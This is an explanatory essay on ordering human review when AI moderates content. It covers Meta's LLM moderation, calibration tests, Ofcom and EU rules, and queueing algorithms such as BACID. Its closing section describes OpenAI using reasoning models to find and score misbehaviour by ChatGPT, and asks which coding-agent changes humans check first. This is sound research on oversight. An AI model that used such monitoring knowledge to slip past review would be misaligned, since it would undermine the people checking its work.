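Accuracy can also improve on average while getting much worse in some languages. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in English and 10 in other languages. If a model makes 72 in English (20% fewer) and 15 in the other languages (50% more), its total is 87, or 13% fewer than the reviewers made. Meta could therefore be right about the average while its employees are right about posts that aren't in English.

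Those employees told the Guardian in November that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Harrison Dupré reported that one described the transition as "really a mess" and had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to get a nuanced case to someone who could help. Heise online reported that employees had earlier complained to the Financial Times about poor performance metrics, and that Meta disputes this.

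Reports differ on how small the remaining teams are. Harrison Dupré wrote that some have half or two thirds of their former staff, whereas bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) described cuts of half or two thirds, which would leave some teams with only a third of their staff.

The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is consistent with what the employees described, but the group counts only the cases it learns of, and it may have become better known. Meta's precision figures show no general decline over the same period, but a decline limited to a few languages or to political accounts would barely affect them.

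Meta's November statement attributed the 13% and 10% figures to "the latest tests", but the Financial Times had already reported them in June. Shortly before that report, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta hasn't said which model it tested. If it tested Gemini, the results don't show how accurate Muse Spark is.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible gains in small languages and the relief for reviewers who now watch horrific material. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones. Meta says its systems do understand slang, emoji and regional code words.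 Its example, which involves no slang, is a fake website for a sporting goods store that a model spotted from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious address.

In October the Oversight Board began research on how the industry should use LLMs for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board discloses that it has had early, confidential access to Meta's deployment, and asks the public for advice on testing, audits, and how cases should get from a model to a person. That routing now largely determines what human reviewers see.

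### When a model reads first

Before this change, a report that wasn't closed automatically could wait in a queue for a person. With an LLM as the first reviewer, a person sees the report only if the model passes it on or the rules reserve the decision for people. LinkedIn's software already decides about a tenth of its queue by confidence. If software decided half or nine tenths of a queue, the model's estimate of its own reliability would matter more than the ranking of the remaining jobs. Severity and predicted views can still determine the order of those jobs, but they can't get a post to a human reviewer once the model has confidently cleared it.

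*Safety-Flag* shows how much models differ in this respect. It tested several models on the same mix of harmful and harmless items. All six general-purpose LLMs in its main evaluation were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. In the setup measured here, people review the items a model is least confident about, and the model decides the rest. The last column below gives the model's error rate on the items it decides, averaged over every possible amount of human review.

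| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Error rate without human review | Average error rate with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 14% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 17% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 46% | 30% |

Sending items to people at random would leave the error rate on the rest unchanged. Choosing them by Qwen's confidence cuts that rate by almost two thirds, compared with only a quarter for OLMo's. Yet OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, so a platform choosing by that measure would have picked the model that missed over half of the harmful items. These are small, fairly old models, and Meta's are surely more accurate, but a more accurate model's confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to when it is wrong.

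A newer comparison, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), found a similar split between two models. Jev's confidence scores identified reliable decisions well enough to guide human review, but Laya's did not, even on a hate speech test where they did well on a standard measure of accuracy.

Asking a model how sure it is may not be enough. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, cite studies in which such answers were poorly calibrated and changed with the wording of the prompt. *Safety-Flag* found them better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities, though coarser. Bachar and colleagues use both, training a second, simple model to predict whether the LLM's decision is correct. Its inputs are the LLM's stated confidence, the probabilities of the LLM's possible answers and how evenly those probabilities are spread. They found that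 having the LLM reason step by step first made its confidence less trustworthy.

Their LLM can answer yes or no, or give one of two reasons it can't decide. If the evidence is unclear, perhaps because a video lacks a transcript, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the rule is unclear, it goes to the people who write the rules. This could have helped with the Kenosha militia's event, where the moderators' instructions seem to have been the problem.

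Bachar and colleagues then set a threshold by cost. A review is worth paying for when

(1 − s) × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

where s is the estimated probability that the LLM is right. They put the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of a mistake, so a person should take the case if the chance of a mistake is above 64%. The formula in their paper is more generous to review. It charges for every mistake the system misses and also gives credit for every mistake it catches, which counts the same benefit twice and lowers the break-even point to 32%.

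The ratio of the cost of a mistake to the cost of a review matters more than this slip. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a mistake on the business a company loses when customers leave. For a credible death threat, a platform might reasonably set that cost at 1,000 times the cost of a review, so even a 0.2% chance of a mistake would justify a human review. A single confidence threshold for all posts would apply the same standard to the threat and to an advert for fake sunglasses.

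No confidence threshold will catch a mistake that the model makes with high confidence. User reports used to offer some protection against such mistakes, but they are no longer an independent check if the same LLM now reviews them and clears the post. An appeal is an independent check only if a person reviews it.

These mistakes may also be slow to correct. Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online. A missed violation enters this training data only if someone reports the post and then appeals. The 2022 ranker, if it is still in use, has a related problem because it learns how reliable each classifier is from reviewers' findings. With half as many human reviews, the margin it adds for uncertainty grows by about 40%. If Meta replaces the missing reviews with the LLM's decisions, the margin shrinks again, but the ranker treats the LLM's mistakes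 as correct decisions.

Meta could find such mistakes by having people recheck a random sample of the model's confident decisions. If they rechecked 1,000 and found ten wrong, the error rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. At a million decisions a day, the model would be making 5,000 to 18,000 mistakes a day. Meta says it continuously evaluates every model it deploys, but it hasn't disclosed whether people recheck a random sample or what they have found.

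## When the law sets the order of review: the UK and EU rules

Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok chose their own ranking rules and can change them without telling anyone. Since March 2025, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, has had some say in how platforms order their reviews. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to have proportionate systems for minimising how long the most serious illegal content stays up, and for swiftly taking down any illegal content they know about. Ofcom's codes of practice describe how to meet these duties, and one of the measures concerns the review queue.

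### The three factors in Ofcom's code

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) tells companies to "prepare and apply a policy in respect of the prioritisation of content for review". The measure covers large services, which have more than seven million monthly users in the UK, and services of any size with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm, such as fraud and terrorism. Their policies must "have regard to" at least three factors.

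| Ofcom's wording | What the code includes under it |
|---|---|
| "minimising the number of United Kingdom users encountering a particular item of illegal content" | Nothing further |
| "the severity of potential harm to United Kingdom users" | Whether the post may be priority illegal content (the offences the Act treats as most serious), the service's own risk assessment, and potential harm to children |
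| "the likelihood that content is illegal content" | Whether a trusted flagger, an organisation with a record of accurate reports, has reported the post |

These are close to the three factors that Facebook announced in 2020. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), which explains the regulator's reasons, cites Facebook's practice as evidence that such a policy is workable. The measure therefore requires little of Meta that it wasn't already doing, and matters more for companies that still review reports in order of arrival.

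Ofcom's 2023 draft used the word "virality", but Ofcom dropped it because companies understood it differently. Under the new wording, a company may consider either how many people might see a post or how many already have. Once a post has stopped spreading, the number of people who have already seen it is a poor guide to how urgently it needs review.

The code does set the order of review in one case. Some services must use software to find copies of known child sexual abuse images and take them down, and human moderators then check a proportion of the matches. Ofcom tells companies to give priority to the matches most likely to be mistakes. This reverses the order of the main queue, where likely violations come first, and it makes sense because the software has already taken the matched images down.

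### What a code obliges a company to do

The measure is not mandatory in itself, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes*. A company that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as having complied with the corresponding duties. If it uses another method, it must record what it did and why that meets the duties. Departing from the code does not by itself make a company liable, but a court must take the code into account where it is relevant.

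The legal certainty gives companies a strong reason to follow the code, particularly since breaking the duties themselves can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. This measure is also easy to follow. Ofcom estimates that a smaller service would spend about £4,000 to £7,000 to set up a simple policy, and tens of thousands of pounds or more to set up a complex one.

The code also says that a company should review a post when it has reason to suspect the post is illegal, and Ofcom accepts that a user's complaint can provide that reason. This measure may matter more to someone whose report nobody reads. Meta's former practice of closing reports after 48 hours would be hard to defend under it if a report pointed to a crime. But the measure doesn't require a human reviewer, so a company could satisfy it by having a language model read the report and clear the post.

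Ofcom's code also directs companies to set their own targets for speed and accuracy, and to staff moderation for sudden surges and for the languages their UK users speak. A speed target that counts only completed reviews would have the same flaw as LinkedIn's average time to catch a violation.

X has submitted to Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). These quarterly reports could show Ofcom how long users wait for a decision, provided that X also counts the user reports that expire or that software closes.

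### Why Ofcom set no weights

Ofcom considered prescribing in detail how companies should moderate, or what results they should achieve. It rejected both options because it lacked the evidence to set either kind of rule, found no consensus on the best approach, and feared that detailed rules might increase harm. These are good reasons, since Meta has never published its severity numbers, and Ofcom would have had to invent its own and apply them to services as different as a video platform and a dating app.

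Some companies wanted even more freedom. Google, Meta and Spotify asked to choose the factors themselves, and Snap and the games industry body Ukie objected that posts were unlikely to go viral on their services. But Logically, a company that works on disinformation, wanted more prescriptive rules, and the National Crime Agency wanted clearer minimum standards for investment in moderation.

Ofcom mostly sided with the companies. It kept the three factors but let each company decide that some are less relevant, or irrelevant, to its service. A company must consider severity when it writes its policy but need not use it to rank posts. LinkedIn's queue, which is ordered only by the likelihood of a violation, could therefore comply if LinkedIn had a reasoned case for leaving out the other factors.

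This freedom weakens Ofcom's answer to Refuge, a charity for victims of domestic abuse. Refuge objected to ranking by virality because so-called honour-based abuse can do great harm without a large audience. Ofcom agreed, and added threats and intimate images as examples, but argued that the severity factor would reduce the risk. Whether it does depends on how much weight the platform gives to severity. As with the constant in Meta's formula, a small change in that weight can move a threat with few predicted views from last place to first, and both orders would satisfy the code.

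Mega, a file-sharing company, objected that nobody can assess a post's severity before reviewing it. Ofcom replied that platforms already use clues such as the category a user picks for a report. The category is enough to rank a complaint about child abuse above one about copyright, but this method fails when users pick the wrong category, as the Scottish councillor did.

Meta objected that it checks posts against its own worldwide rules first, not against UK law. Ofcom allows this if the company has considered how well its rules match the severity of the illegal harm.

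Charities and other groups proposed extra factors, including the risk of death or serious injury, domestic abuse, and how often people save or share a post. Ofcom rejected them all because naming one harm could lower the priority of another that is more common on a particular service. It made an exception for harm to children, whom the Act requires platforms to protect more strongly than adults.

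Trusted flaggers were also contentious. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, questioned whether they are accurate enough to deserve priority, and Ofcom left companies to judge how far to rely on each one. Ordinary users' reports are often wrong or redundant. Ofcom cites Trustpilot, which judged only 12.4% of consumers' reports accurate in 2021, and Reddit, which acted on 6.27% of 31.3 million reports that year. Many of Reddit's remaining reports were duplicates or concerned posts it had already dealt with.

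The measure doesn't require a company to publish its policy. Ofcom can order companies to hand over information, so it could compare their weights privately. But outsiders will still know little more about the order of review than Facebook told them in 2020.

### The crisis measures of 2026

Riots followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, and the government and Parliament pressed for stronger action on the role of online posts in such disorder. Ofcom proposed crisis measures as part of a wider package in June 2025, then moved them ahead of the rest. In its *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on 9 June, Ofcom argues that a platform's usual moderation may not be enough in an exceptional situation.

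Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), events count as a crisis only if they are out of the ordinary and seriously endanger the British public. It must also be highly likely that a significant increase in certain illegal content on the service helped cause the threat, or that the threat has caused or will cause such an increase. The relevant content is terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, and foreign interference.

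The main measure applies to services of any size at high risk of one of these harms, and to large services at medium risk. Each service needs a written plan that lists the warning signs it monitors and names a senior team to deploy when a crisis seems likely. After the crisis, or after 90 days if it continues, the company must record its key decisions and assess whether the plan worked. Under a second measure, large services at medium or high risk must give law enforcement a dedicated channel during a crisis.

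Neither measure changes the ranking factors. They are more useful for bringing in people who can recognise content that ordinary reviewers miss, which was the problem with the Kenosha militia's event. A platform could treat a spike in reports as a warning sign, as a Facebook employee proposed after that shooting. But 455 reports about a single event page might not amount to a significant increase in illegal content across a whole service, so a similar case in the UK might not trigger the plan.

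The measures were not yet in force during the first disorder they might have helped with. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol: criteria and internal assessment methodology*, a reply to a freedom of information request, notes that unrest began in Belfast on the day Ofcom published its decision, and spread across Northern Ireland, Scotland and parts of England. Ofcom could only send platforms an open letter the next day reminding them of their existing duties. Parliament still had to examine the measures, which came into force on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a guide by the law firm Reed Smith.

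### Limiting a post's spread while it waits

Another of Ofcom's June 2025 proposals would have done more to reduce the harm from a badly ordered queue. It would have stopped recommender systems, the software that chooses posts for users' feeds, from showing a post with signs of illegality "unless and until it has been reviewed", the technology news site DIGIT reported.

Suppose a post gets 1,000 views an hour, 800 of them through recommendations. It should be reviewed within an hour, but a ranking error keeps it in the queue for 24. If the post is illegal, the error adds 23,000 harmful views. If the platform stops recommending the post when it enters the queue, the same error adds only 4,600. The reduction could be larger, because each prevented view might have led to others.

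Lawful posts lose views too. If the post breaks no law, it still loses 19,200 views during 24 hours without recommendations. It may get some of them back later, but a post about tonight's demonstration is of little use tomorrow. Ofcom found that ranking a queue does not in itself harm freedom of expression. That finding is much harder to defend when posts near the bottom of the queue lose their audience for longer.

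Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how likely the post is to be illegal and how the harm of showing an illegal post compares with the harm of hiding a lawful one. If a view of an illegal post does nine times as much harm as the loss of a view of a lawful one, a hold does more good than harm when the chance of illegality exceeds 10%. With a ratio of 99 to one, which might suit terrorist propaganda, the threshold falls to 1%. A platform that applied a low threshold to every kind of post would suppress a lot of ordinary argument.

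A hold can also distort the ranking. The post in the example now gets 200 views an hour, so a ranker like Meta's would give it a fifth of its former priority. If the post is lawful, it would wait longer because the platform had restricted it. To avoid this, the ranker needs to count the views a held post is losing as well as those it still gets.

Ofcom adopted the proposal in a narrower form. Its decision of 16 November, *Online Safety* (2026), recommends action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. In the minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) says the measures will protect child users from suspected illegal content "while it is assessed". Neither description mentions adults' feeds.

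The narrower version restricts lawful speakers much less, since adults can still see their posts. But it prevents only a small share of the views that a ranking error causes. If children account for 100 of the 800 recommended views an hour, holding posts back from their feeds reduces the views caused by the error from 23,000 to 20,700.

The measure is not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object. If it doesn't, Ofcom issues the change, which takes effect 21 days later, in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. The crisis measures took almost five months from Ofcom's decision.

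The compromise is unlikely to satisfy either side in the wider dispute over the Act. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a lawyer's commentary, Smith (2026) reports that the Act's supporters find Ofcom too cautious, while critics complain that the Act's design leads platforms to remove too many users' posts. A hold is still easier to reverse than a removal, provided somebody eventually reviews the post.

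### The EU's rule on who goes first

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. Article 22 requires platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers acting within their area of expertise, but the Act doesn't list ranking factors. National regulators award trusted flagger status to organisations that show expertise, independence from platforms, and care and accuracy in their reporting. Ofcom's measure, by contrast, allows a company to decide, after consideration, to give trusted flaggers no priority.

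The Act gives priority to reports from approved organisations regardless of severity, so a report of counterfeit handbags from one of them gets priority over a teenager's report of a threat against her. A platform can still choose to review the threat first, but the Act does not entitle her to that.

Giving some reports priority also leaves less reviewer time for the rest. Suppose reviewers can decide 1,000 reports a day and 1,500 arrive. If 200 come from trusted flaggers, reviewers can decide only 800 of the other 1,300, or 62%, compared with 67% if no reports had priority. If 800 come from trusted flaggers, the share falls to 29%. The Act's recitals therefore call for a limit on the number of trusted flaggers. A regulator can also suspend or revoke a flagger's trusted status if it submits too many inaccurate reports.

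The EU does more than the UK code to keep human reviewers involved in appeals. Platforms may use software to decide a first report, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make them solely by automated means. The rule covers complaints from people who reported illegal content as well as from those whose posts the platform removed. Meta's automatic closing of appeals, as in the Holocaust denial case, would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the user were in the EU. But "supervise" is vague, and a platform might argue that having staff check samples of a model's decisions counts.

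Even when a person reviews a complaint, it may contain little useful information. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, reached preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly hard to report illegal content and that their appeals did not appear to let users explain themselves or supply evidence. An explanation can matter a great deal in cases like that of the beaten Syrian activist, whom the post did not name.

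Platforms must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. TikTok's accuracy figure for late 2025 probably comes from one of these reports. The largest platforms have to break the indicators down by official EU language, which makes it harder for a good average to hide poor results in Maltese or Bulgarian. The rule doesn't require separate figures for Arabic, Urdu or Burmese, which are not official EU languages. An error rate for posts that software removed also doesn't measure how many violations the software cleared or ranked too low for moderators to review.

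## A proposed alternative: review the posts where a human decision would change most

The UK and EU rules leave platforms to decide how much severity, reach and likelihood of a violation should count. Lykouris and Weng's 2024 paper on deferring to moderators (revised in 2025) replaces separate weights with a single test, which is whether a human review is likely to correct a serious mistake by the software. They use a mathematical model to argue that fixed thresholds fail this test, and that rankers that learn the way Meta's does can fail it too.

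### What a review is worth

In the model, time runs in short periods, and at most one new post arrives in each. A post does either harm or good in every period it stays up, and removing one that does good is a mistake. The software can detect a post's type, but only a human review reveals whether the post does harm or good, and how much.

Until then the software has to keep the post or remove it, and it picks whichever has the smaller expected loss. With c for the cost, that loss is

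r = min(average of max(c, 0), average of max(−c, 0))

The first term is the expected loss from keeping the post, and the second is the expected loss from removing it. Because the model assumes that reviewers are always right, r is also what a review gains in each period. The calculation for two types of post looks like this:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | +1 or −1, equally likely | +5 (80% chance) or −5 (20% chance) |
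| Average cost | 0 | +3 |
| Expected loss if kept | 0.5 | 4 |
| Expected loss if removed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best decision without a review | Either | Remove |
| Gain from a review | 0.5 | 1 |

Reviewing a type 2 post gains twice as much as reviewing a type 1 post, because without review one removal in five would take down a post worth 5. A system that sends its least confident decisions to people would still choose type 1, where the software's decision is no better than a guess. Fixed thresholds on expected harm can lead to the same mistake, because type 1 falls in the middle of the range sent to reviewers, while type 2 may be far enough above that range to be removed automatically.

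Meta's formula gives harmless posts a severity of zero, so the expected severity is 0.5 for type 1 and 4 for type 2, which ranks the two correctly. But a third type whose harm is always +5 would rank above both, and reviewing it would change nothing if the software was going to remove it anyway.

How much this counts against Meta depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. If they stay up, a review prevents the expected loss from keeping them, which is the chance of a violation multiplied by its severity. Meta's formula calculates this, so it is right for these posts. Meta probably moved more posts into this group when it raised its threshold for automatic removal in January 2025. For posts that the software has already removed, the correct measure is the expected loss from removal, which is close to what HIPO estimates.

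The main queue may contain both posts that are still up and posts that have already been removed. Lykouris and Weng write that, in the system Makhijani and colleagues simulated, a borderline post could join the review queue even after Facebook's classifier had removed it. If Meta ranked these removed posts by likely severity, moderators would first see the clearest violations, which are the removals least worth checking.

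The test requires platforms to measure harm and wrongful removal on one scale. Suppose a post has a 2% chance of being a threat, which would count as a loss of 100 if kept, and a 98% chance of being a harmless remark, which would count as a loss of 1 if removed. Keeping the post has an expected loss of 2 and removing it 0.98, so the software would remove a post that is almost certainly harmless. A platform that dislikes this result has to assign a larger loss to wrongful removals.

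### When to stop adding posts to the queue

A post that would stay relevant for ℓ periods loses r × ℓ if nobody ever reviews it. If someone reviews it after d periods, it loses only r × d, but reviewing it makes other posts wait. Lykouris and Weng show with a simple example that a platform can't ignore either loss. In their example, one post arrives each period, and the only reviewer finishes a post every two periods on average.

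Without human review, the platform loses r × ℓ on every post. An ideal schedule would review half of the posts immediately and lose half as much. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows by one post every two periods. Eventually each post waits longer than its lifetime, and the reviewer spends all her time on posts that no longer matter. Fixed thresholds don't reliably solve this, because if they exclude any type of post from review, the platform does no better than it would without reviewers on a day when every post is of that type.

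Lykouris and Weng's alternative is called BACID, for Balanced Admission for Classification, Idiosyncrasy and Delay. It sends a post to the queue only if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1 ÷ √(K × ℓ), with K the number of types and ℓ here the longest lifetime of any type. If types 1 and 2 both have a lifetime of 5,000 periods, β is 1/100. The software then admits a type 1 post if no more than 25 are waiting, and a type 2 post if no more than 50 are.

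The left side of the rule represents the loss a review would avoid, and the right side represents the delay it would cause. Queue length can measure delay because the number of posts waiting, added up over all periods, equals their total waiting time. When reviewers fall behind and the queues grow, the software admits fewer posts. It admits more when reviewers catch up, so nobody has to forecast arrivals or adjust a threshold.

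To choose the next post for review, BACID picks the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, then takes the oldest post of that type. Moderators therefore still see posts of the same type in order of arrival, though the admission rule keeps the queue short. Severity affects which posts enter the queue and how many can wait, but not their order within a type. A platform would need to define types narrowly, or a threat could wait behind dozens of milder posts.

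### What the theorems promise

Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its average extra loss per period compared with an idealised schedule. This schedule treats posts as a continuous flow and reviews them without delay, as long as the work balances within every window of w periods. In the worst case, the extra loss of a machine-only or human-only policy grows in proportion to ℓ. BACID's extra loss is at most of order w√(Kℓ), plus a term for the number of types.

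I use the constants in the proofs to make a rough comparison for the example with one reviewer, with type 1 posts (r = 0.5) and a window of one period.

| Lifetime of a post | Machine only, at least | Everything to humans, at least | BACID, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 25 | 8 | 21 |
| 10,000 periods | 2,500 | 833 | 201 |

The guarantee is very useful for posts that stay relevant for a long time but of little use for short-lived ones. Lykouris and Weng also prove that in some settings every fixed rule of this kind has an extra loss of at least √ℓ ÷ 6, so a better rule could reduce the constants but not remove the square root.

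The number of types is a bigger practical problem, because a platform that defines types narrowly has thousands of them. An extended version of BACID groups types that take about equally long to review and learns from features they share. Its guarantee does not depend on K, but in the worst case the loss grows with ℓ^(2/3), which is faster than the square root of ℓ.

In a simulation over 500,000 periods, two types of post arrived at a combined rate of 0.6 per period. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 of every 5,000 periods, enough to review three quarters of arriving posts, and two worked for the rest, enough to review a sixth. BACID's extra loss stayed close to zero. All five policies that didn't use the current queue did much worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period. But the posts were invented, and BACID was given the true distribution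 of their costs.

### Selective labels, and why optimism doesn't cure them

A real platform has to learn from its reviewers how much harm each type of post does. If the software wrongly treats a type as harmless, reviewers may never see it, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

Meta's ranker handles this optimistically, by adding a margin to the scores of models with few reviewed posts. Lykouris and Weng tested the same idea inside BACID, using an optimistic estimate of r for each type of post, and found a case where it fails completely. In that case, text posts are harmful half the time and have a lifetime of 10,000 periods, while videos are harmful 95% of the time and have a lifetime of 1,000 periods.

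With these numbers, β is about 0.007. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software stops admitting videos to the queue once eight are waiting, but it lets at least 35 text posts wait. Text posts arrive faster than the reviewer can decide them, so their queue stays longer, and she always takes the next post from it. In the simulation she never opened a video, so the software's estimate of the average cost of videos stayed at zero, and it left them all on the platform.

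Keeping a video has an expected loss of 0.95 per period, compared with 0.05 for removing it. A few reviews would have corrected the decision on every later video. Optimism does not account for this benefit because it considers only the most a review could gain on the post being reviewed, which is small for a short-lived video.

The remedy is a second queue that holds one post. When this queue is empty, the software adds a post if it can't yet determine whether posts of that type are harmful or harmless on average. The next free reviewer takes this post first. The optimistic version of BACID handles all other posts. With the second queue, the software identified the videos as harmful early in the simulation.

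By the paper's confidence formula, about a hundred reviews are enough to settle the question for videos. Because the average cost of text posts is exactly zero, the software would need about 1.8 million reviews before it stopped giving them the special place, but the simulated reviewer could complete only about 50,000 in total. Each of those reviews still corrects a decision on one post, but it gives the software no useful information about text posts as a type.

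Learning adds terms to the guarantee, and the largest of them shrink as the number of periods T grows. If every type is clearly harmful or clearly harmless on average, the loss returns to the order of √ℓ once T reaches about ℓ. Otherwise, this takes about ℓ^1.5 periods, or a million periods for a lifetime ℓ of 10,000.

The failure also requires fairly special conditions. When Lykouris and Weng varied the lifetime of the videos, optimism did little damage if the videos were very short-lived, because each mistake mattered little. It also did little damage if the videos lived almost as long as text posts, because reviewers then began to see them. The example also involves an optimistic version of BACID rather than Meta's ranker, which doesn't choose posts by queue length and should eventually send reviewers some posts from a neglected model.

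Neither method would find the coded invitation to children described earlier. The second queue is used to measure whether a type of post is harmful on average, and a few hundred reviews would show that ordinary comments are not. After that, the queue would not prioritize a rare dangerous comment among them.

### If reviewers make mistakes

The assumption that matters most is that reviewers are always right. If they instead misjudge the same fixed share of harmful and harmless posts, and their decision always replaces the software's, the gain from a review falls by that error rate multiplied by the damage a wrong decision would do.

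| Reviewers' error rate | Gain from reviewing type 1 | Gain from reviewing type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Above an error rate of 12.5%, type 1 becomes the better use of a reviewer's time, which reverses the main lesson of the original example. At 20%, reviewers are no more accurate on type 2 than software that removes every post, and above 20% review makes the decisions worse.

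A platform could correct for this if it knew how often its reviewers were wrong on each type of post. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why that is difficult. Methods for dividing decisions between people and software often need either a human prediction for every case or correct answers that don't come from the same people. Platforms rarely have either, because they usually record the reviewer's decision as the correct answer.

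Mistakes that reviewers share are worse than random ones. If reviewers clear every event like the Kenosha militia's, the learning version of BACID will rate that type as harmless with high confidence and stop using its special place in the review queue to get human decisions on it. Lykouris and Weng leave open how to account for reviewers of varying skill.

### Posts that fade and classifiers that drift

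The model also assumes that a post does the same harm in every period of a known lifetime. Under that assumption, a ten-hour wait removes a tenth of the possible benefit of reviewing a post with a 100-hour lifetime. But real posts tend to get their views early. In the earlier example of Meta's forecasts, the faster-fading post gets 63% of its remaining views in ten hours. BACID would therefore underestimate the harm done while the fastest-spreading posts wait for review.

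Finally, the typical harm from each type of post never changes in the model, but in practice a riot or a new slur can change it within hours. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge that the systems Facebook's engineers described don't depend on these assumptions. Meta's ranker gives older decisions less weight, and BACID would need to do something similar.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) deals with software whose reliability drifts over time. Its threshold for automation depends on the human queue and the drift. One of its rules gives up a little accuracy for a faster response, and another uses the queue as a buffer while the software is unreliable. But beyond a certain combination of arrivals and drift, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly.

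### Ordering a queue by labels that may be wrong

BACID decides which posts to admit, but a platform may already have a queue sorted by a classifier's labels. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows how to order such a queue when some labels are wrong. Its Pcµ rule gives each label the average delay cost of all the posts that carry it, including the mislabelled ones, rather than treating every post labelled benign as benign. The reviewer then takes the oldest post from the label where another minute's delay adds the most cost per minute of review work.

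In one of the paper's examples, 30% of posts are benign and 70% are harmful. Reviewers decide benign posts twice as fast as harmful ones, and delaying a harmful post is treated as ten times as bad as delaying a benign one. If the classifier labels a fifth of the harmful posts as benign, 32% of the posts labelled benign are harmful. Under the obvious method, a post labelled benign is reviewed first only after it has waited 6.6 times as long as the oldest post labelled harmful, compared with 1.7 times as long under the Pcµ rule.

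Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule does better in the limit as the queue approaches full capacity. The proof requires each further minute a post waits to do more harm than the last. This assumption fits a video that is starting to go viral, but not a post whose audience has moved on, and they accept that the harm per minute can't rise forever.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated moderation queue, using real online comments and language models fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. With ten classes of post, the rule led to less harm from delays than the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers also argue that platforms should choose classifiers by how much harm their mistakes cause through delays, since this can differ greatly between two equally accurate models.

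In the 2025 revision of their paper, Lykouris and Weng also report experiments on online comments, in which their algorithm made substantially fewer wrong decisions than existing moderation practice. Online comments make a better test than invented posts, but the experiments are still simulations, whereas a platform's real reviewers get tired, disagree and follow flawed instructions.

Selective labels also affect the Pcµ rule, because it relies on an estimate of how often the classifier is wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that estimates based mainly on reviewed posts may be biased. In their example, a platform estimates from its records that the classifier mislabels 2% of harmful posts, when the true figure is 20%. A post labelled benign must then wait 3.7 times as long as one labelled harmful, instead of 1.7 times. Reviewers open fewer posts labelled benign, so the platform finds fewer of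 the mistakes that would correct its estimate.

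## What this teaches about ordering expert review of AI outputs

The same queueing problem arises wherever work comes in faster than qualified people can check it. Lykouris and Weng expect their findings to apply to other tasks with too few human reviewers, and checking AI output has become one of those tasks. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents (AI systems that write and submit code changes) and concludes that human attention is becoming the scarce resource. It calls for research on which of the agents' changes people should review first.

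The three factors that platforms use all have counterparts when an expert checks a model's answers, code or training labels. Severity becomes the cost of an error. Predicted virality becomes reliance, meaning how many people, later steps or trained models will use the output. Likelihood of violation becomes the chance that the output is wrong. Multiplying them gives a ranking score like Meta's, as in this invented example:

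| Output | Chance of error | Cost per use if wrong | Uses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug dose for one patient | 0.02 | 5,000 | 1 | 100 |
| An online shop's help page | 0.10 | 1 | 2,000 | 200 |
| An instruction for labelling 50,000 training examples | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 250 |

The dose ranks last, although most people would want a doctor to check it first. Platforms have the same problem with a threat that only its target reads, and Meta's remedy works here too. Adding 10 uses to every output raises the dose's score to 1,100 and barely changes the other two scores.

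### What an error costs

AI labs have begun using models to estimate severity. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for things the assistant did wrong and score the severity of each from 0 to 7. More capable models gave scores closer to those of human experts, with GPT-5 closer than o3 and o3 closer than o1.

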